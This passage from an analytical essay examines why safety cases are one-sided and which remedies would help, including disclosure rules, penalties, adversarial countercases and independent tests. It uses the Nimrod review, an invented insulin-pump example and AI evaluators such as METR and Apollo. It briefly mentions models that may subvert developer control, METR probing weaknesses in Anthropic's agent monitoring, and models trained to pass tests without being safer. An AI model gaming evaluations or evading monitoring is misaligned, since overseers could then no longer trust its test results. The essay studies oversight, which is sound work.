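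Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot send those supervisors away when it dislikes their findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, but the point still holds.

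### Independence in a small field

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. These arrangements remove the most obvious reason for evaluators to be lenient. But evaluators also need access, which only the companies can grant. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, so it has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company.

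Gyges also doubts METR's independence because of its staff's personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is a real weakness, though METR's disclosure at least lets readers allow for it. Such ties are also hard to avoid, because few people understand these models well enough to assess them, and many of those people have worked together.

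Goodfire is an even less convincing opponent. Its researchers study the internal workings of models and report their findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping OpenAI find faults is not the same as judging its safety case.

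Even a fully independent expert would have trouble meeting the condition of competence. A pump reviewer can measure the flow and compare it with the label, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' test scores, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the usual methods of testing AI, such as random tests and red-teaming, give very low confidence.

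### Who argues that the model is dangerous

Apollo Research's work comes closest to testing a safety case claim by claim. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Each claim favours the developer, so it is clear what kind of finding would count against OpenAI.

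Cotra doubts that the industry is ready for this, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Checking four agreed claims also leaves everything else unexamined. If the main danger lies outside them, Apollo could correctly confirm all four and still miss it, just as a reviewer could confirm every claim about the hazards in the pump's log and miss one that the log omits.

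Apollo, METR and Transluce are all supposed to find out what is true, which makes them neutral investigators rather than advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's terms. Neutral investigators may work well enough here. In the model, they do too little work because their pay depends on the final decision, whereas these assessors can build a reputation by publishing useful findings for or against a model's safety. But nobody in these arrangements has the job of making the strongest case that a model is too dangerous to train or release.

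METR (2026) came closest to being an assigned opponent, because it had to attack a safeguard rather than judge whether a document was persuasive. In early 2026, it looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new ones, some of which have since been fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. But the exercise covered one part of the argument, and a reviewer who finds a flaw in the monitoring has no duty to argue that the whole system is unsafe.

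The risk cases that Clymer and colleagues proposed would create that duty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is sceptical, noting that the idea has failed to persuade some safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, which reviewed risk cases and rejected them. It also objects that Clymer and colleagues covered them only briefly. Neither objection shows that a risk case would fail if read alongside the developer's safety case. An AI company could try this with the assessors it already has. One team would review the safety case, and another, paid through a fund the company does not control, would argue that the case is wrong.

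## Why the two explanations call for different remedies

Having a second team argue against a safety case is expensive, and critics have also proposed cheaper remedies, such as new definitions, disclosure rules and penalties. How well each remedy would work depends on why safety cases are one-sided, as an invented example illustrates.

A reviewer starts out 50% confident that a system is safe. A safe system has a 90% chance of passing an ordinary test, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance, whatever the other tests show. The author reports five passes and nothing else.

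If the reviewer takes the report at face value, each pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five passes multiply them by 1.8⁵, or about 18.9. The reviewer started at even odds, so the new odds are about 18.9 to 1, or about 95% confidence that the system is safe.

Now suppose the reviewer learns that the author ran ten tests and will show only five that passed. The author can do this whenever at least five tests pass, which happens more than 99.9% of the time with a safe system and 62.3% of the time with an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio is about 1/0.623, or 1.6, so the same report now justifies only 62% confidence.

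If the author then discloses everything, the reviewer may see five passes and five failures. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The odds become 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.006 to 1, and confidence falls below 1%.

An honest author who ran only five easy tests could submit a report that looks the same. A safe system passes each of these tests 99% of the time and an unsafe one 95% of the time. Five passes multiply the odds that the system is safe by (0.99/0.95)⁵, or about 1.23, which raises even odds to 55% confidence. A disclosure rule would not change this report, because it already contains every test the author ran.

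This author needed a harder test. An accurate pump passes the test at 1 millilitre an hour 95% of the time, and a faulty one passes 10% of the time. A single pass would therefore have raised the reviewer's confidence that the pump was accurate from 50% to 90%, and a single failure would have cut it to 5%.

Disclosure therefore repairs deliberate omission, but repairing a biased search requires changing the question. Some gaps fall between the two, as when the pump engineers discarded an unfavorable result in good faith because they blamed it on badly seated tubing. Requiring engineers to report every run would reveal that result, but requiring only the important results would not.

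Omission also harms honest authors. Suppose half of all authors run exactly five ordinary tests and report whatever happens, while the other half run ten and report only five that passed. A reviewer who can't tell them apart should expect a report of five passes from 79.5% of safe systems and 32.7% of unsafe ones. Such a report justifies only 71% confidence that the system is safe, although an honest author's five passes would justify 95% if the reviewer knew that no other tests had been run. A company with good results therefore has reason to want a disclosure rule that also binds its competitors.

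### Asking why the system might be unsafe

In the 2014 mailing-list discussion, Rae suggested asking what tests would reveal that a system lacks the properties it needs. This question would have helped whoever wrote the easy tests. An unsafe system would pass all five of them 77% of the time, so they are poor at revealing the problem.

Leveson's proposal that certification should try to show a system is unsafe has the same advantage. QNX found more than twenty overlooked problems after making a change like this, though it had no comparison group.

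The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group has proposed a more balanced definition of a safety case, under which authors would argue, "without bias", for a system's unsafe characteristics as well as its safe ones. The group acknowledges that changing the wording is the easy part. An organisation that adopted the definition might have to revisit every safety case it is responsible for.

The group also recommends asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?" rather than "Am I right?", because the second question will mostly draw replies from those who agree. It wants people to be encouraged to play devil's advocate in meetings, and senior managers to reject attempts to suppress hazards. The group is modest about what this can achieve, and cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the best we can do is learn to recognise situations in which mistakes are likely.

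An author can follow an instruction to describe unsafe characteristics, but an instruction to write "without bias" is harder to follow because biased people don't notice their bias. Hobbs writes that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

A regulator can also ask for balance while still demanding a favourable conclusion. The working group preferred the nuclear regulator's older definition of a safety case because it did not require anybody to show that a site was safe. But a recent edition of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide to safety cases, which covers text drafted by artificial intelligence, defines a safety case as a structured argument "to justify nuclear safety". The regulator also expects a balanced view of the risks and a clear account of weaknesses in the design and in the case itself. Measuring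 the effect of definitions by comparing nuclear and military safety cases would therefore require nuclear cases written under the older wording.

The regulator is also under pressure to make safety cases simpler. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced an update to its guidance after a government taskforce called for a "fundamental reset". Shorter documents are easier to check, but an author who has to make cuts may first remove doubts that seem settled.

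### Hawkins's method

Hawkins makes doubt part of the order of work. His method has six stages:

1. The authors write one level of the argument, for example that the pump is safe because its design controls every hazard in the log.
2. The same authors list significant challenges to that level, including its assumptions and context.
3. They choose a response to each challenge. They can rebut it, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence in the disputed point, require evidence from the people who will operate the system, or monitor the problem in service.
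4. They carry out these responses, then return to the first stage for the next level down.
5. People who took no part in writing the case review it, preferably at several points during development.
6. The authors watch for new counter-evidence once the system is in use and update the case.

In Hawkins's insulin pump example, the authors discover the allergy and raise four other challenges: the design document may not match the manufactured pump, users may modify the pump, users may ignore the user's guide, and the hazard log may be incomplete. They rebut the worry about modifications with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. To address the worry about the hazard log, they examine how engineers compiled it and set up a way for users to report new hazards.

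The timing is a strength because authors challenge each claim before they build several more layers of argument on it, and while the design is still fairly easy to change. Hawkins also wants to keep answered challenges available in a separate view, so that readers can check them without losing track of the main argument.

Hawkins's method works less well if the author is an advocate, because it lets the author decide which doubts are serious enough to address. He tells authors to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the case, and accepts that some levels may have none. This is sensible advice for honest engineers, who could otherwise spend months on trivial doubts.

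The pump company could raise the doubt that a scale was out of calibration and answer it with a calibration certificate. It could then question whether the alarm is loud enough and answer that with a sound measurement. The finished case would record these doubts and their answers, but not the three late alarms with nutrient solution.

Such a list could mislead a reviewer more than a plain report of easy tests. Suppose the company describes five easy tests as serious attempts to break the system. If the reviewer believes that a safe system would survive each attempt 95% of the time and an unsafe one only 10% of the time, five successes seem to justify more than 99.99% confidence that the system is safe, when the true figure is still 55%.

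Answers to doubts can also become excuses. Haddon-Cave quotes a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, about the "Apologetic Safety Case", which admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explains why this is acceptable. Its authors avoid uncomfortable truths so that developers don't have to consider an expensive redesign. If such an author is asked to list more doubts, they may just explain those away too.

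### What became of "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted to change both the question that safety cases answer and the people who answer it. In *The Nimrod Review*, he recommended that the Ministry of Defence rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He defined a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). He agreed with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe.

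He also wanted the armed services or the regulator to write the cases themselves instead of paying industry to do it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, nobody had helped write the aircraft's safety case and very few people knew it existed. An RAF commander pointed out that air and ground crews know most about how their aircraft operate and have the greatest personal interest in safety. A contractor may lack that knowledge and incentive.

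In a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the Ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. But the Ministry rejected the new name, according to *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a review of the new Military Aviation Authority (MAA) by the MAA External Audit Panel. The Ministry thought the name would cause confusion and believed it could achieve the same purpose without the change.

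The Ministry accepted the new definition for military aviation, and the panel found it in the regulations. But the definition may not have lasted. In 2021 the SCSC group quoted an MAA definition that called for a "compelling" case that an air system is safe.

The attempt to change who writes safety cases had mixed results. Those responsible for operating an aircraft now own its safety case in service, but manufacturers still supply the initial one and the design evidence. A manufacturer can therefore still leave out an unfavourable test result before the Ministry starts writing. The panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent.

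Renaming the safety case a "Risk Case" would probably have done little for the Nimrod. People could have approached a Risk Case with the same belief that the aircraft was safe, and BAE could still have left the number of open hazards out of its presentation. Moving the work in-house would have removed BAE's reason to make unfinished work look complete, but not the Ministry's own wish to keep the aircraft flying.

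### Making omission harder and more expensive

A disclosure rule works best if the reviewer can tell when something is missing. The rule could require the pump company to number every test run before it starts and record the numbers in a log open to the reviewer. An author who reports only runs 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10 would then have to explain the missing runs. The engineers could still argue that a run was spoiled, but the reviewer would see its result and judge the explanation.

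Penalties deter only authors who know they have something to hide, and they have to be large if detection is unlikely. Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry seek repayment from BAE for its work on the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry accepted this in principle and referred it to its commercial and legal staff. If a contractor had to repay the cost of the whole safety case, a little over £400,000, but faced only a 5% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be about £20,000. A contractor hoping for more work from the same customer could easily think that risk worth taking.

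Regulators can also make honesty less risky. Nuclear operators in Britain must review their safety cases periodically, typically every ten years. The nuclear regulator's guide says that an operator who openly identifies shortfalls and proposes ways to correct them should usually avoid formal enforcement. Concession requests gave QNX a similar way to admit faults and correct them later.

The invented concealment model shows how leniency could work. The pump company gained £2.85 million by hiding its late alarms, because disclosure cut its chance of approval from 90% to 60%. Suppose the regulator instead gave an 80% chance of approval to a company that reported the fault and agreed to repair it. Ignoring the cost of the repair, hiding the alarms would then gain only £0.95 million (0.1 × £9.5 million). That is less than the £1 million expected penalty at a 5% chance of detection, so the regulator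 would deter concealment without catching more companies. It would still have to make sure that the company carried out the repair.

An assessor's incentives depend on who chooses and pays them, so the regulator could appoint the pump company's assessor and charge the company for the work. Changing how the safety case's author is paid may achieve less, since the agents in Moore and colleagues' bargaining experiment favoured their own side even when paid a flat fee.

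None of these measures would help an engineer who honestly tested the pump at three ordinary flow rates. The engineer could submit every log and sign a statement that nothing is missing. Fines and a different paymaster would not make the engineer think of testing at the lowest rate. The measures could do some harm if a reviewer who has checked that the report is complete assumes that the tests were good.

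### Disclosing the author's interests

Some disclosure rules cover the author's interests rather than the test results. For example, a safety case could state on its first page that the company paid the author and will profit from approval. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether such a warning helps.

In one experiment, participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. In some of the pairs where the adviser wanted a high estimate, the experimenters told the estimator about this incentive.

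Advisers who were rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who were rewarded for high estimates suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did. Estimators who knew gave the advice less weight, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may also feel freer to exaggerate once they know the listener has been warned.

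This result counts against the part of the defence of advocacy that relies on readers to allow for an author's known bias. But guessing the value of coins is very different from reviewing a pump, and a professional reviewer already knows that the company wants approval, so they would learn almost nothing from a declaration of interest. The numbered test log would be more useful, because it reveals results and leaves the author less room to exaggerate.

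### Sincere authors in a company that needs approval

If a company's need for approval leads its engineers to sincerely believe their own arguments, remedies have to address both the company and the engineers. Penalties for concealment are unlikely to have much effect on engineers who don't think they are concealing anything. Asking engineers to list weaknesses in their arguments may help, but the evidence is mixed. Listing weaknesses made business students much less biased about a lawsuit, but it did not reduce overconfidence in practising lawyers.

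Timing may matter more. In the bargaining experiment, people who read the evidence before learning which side they were on were less biased. Before choosing anyone to write the safety case, a company could ask its engineers what might make the pump unsafe and have them agree on which tests to run and what would count as a failure. An engineer who later came to believe the pump was safe would then find it harder to dismiss a bad result. Nobody seems to have tested this with safety cases.

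The company would still have reasons to choose an optimistic author and allow little time for tests that might reveal problems. A regulator could change that by refusing any case that lacks a serious search for danger, even if every reported result is good. The company would then have a reason to pay for the search, because it wants approval. But the regulator would have to judge whether the search was serious, for example by asking Rae's question about each test. Otherwise the company could submit a long list of weak tests.

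### A test that the author did not choose

In the 2014 discussion, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard said British nuclear regulators required "independent confidence building measures". People separate from the supplier run checks that could, in principle, disprove the claim that the system is acceptable. Nobody needs to know why the author's case is one-sided to run these checks.

Suppose an opponent runs one hard test on the system in the worked example. A safe system passes this test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. The table shows the reviewer's confidence after the author reports five passes, and again after the opponent's result.

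| How the author got five passes | Before the opponent's test | If the system passes | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran five ordinary tests and reported all of them | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| Ran ten ordinary tests and showed only five passes | 62% | 94% | 8% |
| Ran five easy tests and reported all of them | 55% | 92% | 6% |

A pass puts the reviewer above 90% in every row. A failure gives the reviewer a strong reason to investigate even if the author was honest and competent. An opponent could also help when the cause is carelessness, as it partly was with the Nimrod, because somebody would have to read the reports and count the open hazards.

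The needs of a team writing a countercase still depend on why the safety case is one-sided. If the safety case is an advocate's argument, the team needs the company's records. If its author is honest but has a narrow view, the team needs the means to run new tests. If the company's engineers have spent years convincing themselves that the system is safe, the team needs some independence from them.

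Opponents can be one-sided too, as the SCSC group warns. An opponent who runs the hard test twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure if the pump is safe, and is almost certain to see one if it is unsafe. If the opponent reports one failure and hides the passes, the likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe is 0.64, so a reviewer who was 50% confident that the pump is safe should lower that to 39%. A reviewer who took the failure at face value would lower it to 5% and might reject a safe pump. The opponent should therefore have to disclose every run, just as the author does.

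Independent tests also cost money, and some systems are too large or dangerous to test this way. If a regulator had good evidence that most authors were honest but asked poor questions, it might do better to improve their test plans than to pay for an opponent on every project.

### How little research tests the remedies

Regulators have little evidence to guide that choice. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found very little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. The main study they discuss relied on published literature and on interviews in which people assessed their own work. They call accounts of big projects that used safety cases successfully "little more than detailed anecdotes". They don't conclude that safety cases fail. They think researchers should compare them with the alternatives and find out when and how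 they help.

This is hard to test. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay to do the same safety work twice just to compare the results. Serious accidents are also rare, so a researcher might wait years for enough of them to study.

Habli and his colleagues therefore want researchers to set out, step by step, how a method is supposed to work and then check each step. They sketch a study of aircraft software that compares a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the dangers better, then count safety events over five years. A more rigorous argument might make little difference to a familiar wheel-braking system but help much more with software that taxis an aircraft without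 a pilot.

The same approach could test Hawkins's method. A new list of challenges should soon lead sincere authors to run different tests and make some changes to the design, whereas advocates may add to the list without changing the test plan. Researchers could see the difference within months, without waiting for an accident. Habli and colleagues also suggest that an effect might appear only when developers expect a rigorous review by a regulator. If that were true of Hawkins's method, its success would depend partly on incentives, even though it works by changing the question.

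By their standard, an example that only illustrates a method has "explanatory value, but no external validity". This applies to Hawkins's insulin pump example, which he invented to explain his method. He leaves trials on more complex systems and assessment by independent developers to further work.

A regulator with many similar applicants could learn more by assigning remedies at random. It could ask some pump makers for a complete test log, some for a serious attempt to break each main claim, and some for both. It would then run a few hard tests of its own on every pump. If the logs contained many failures that companies would otherwise have left out, omission would be the larger problem. If the logs contained few such failures but the attempts to break claims found new faults, the regulator should worry more about which tests authors think of running.
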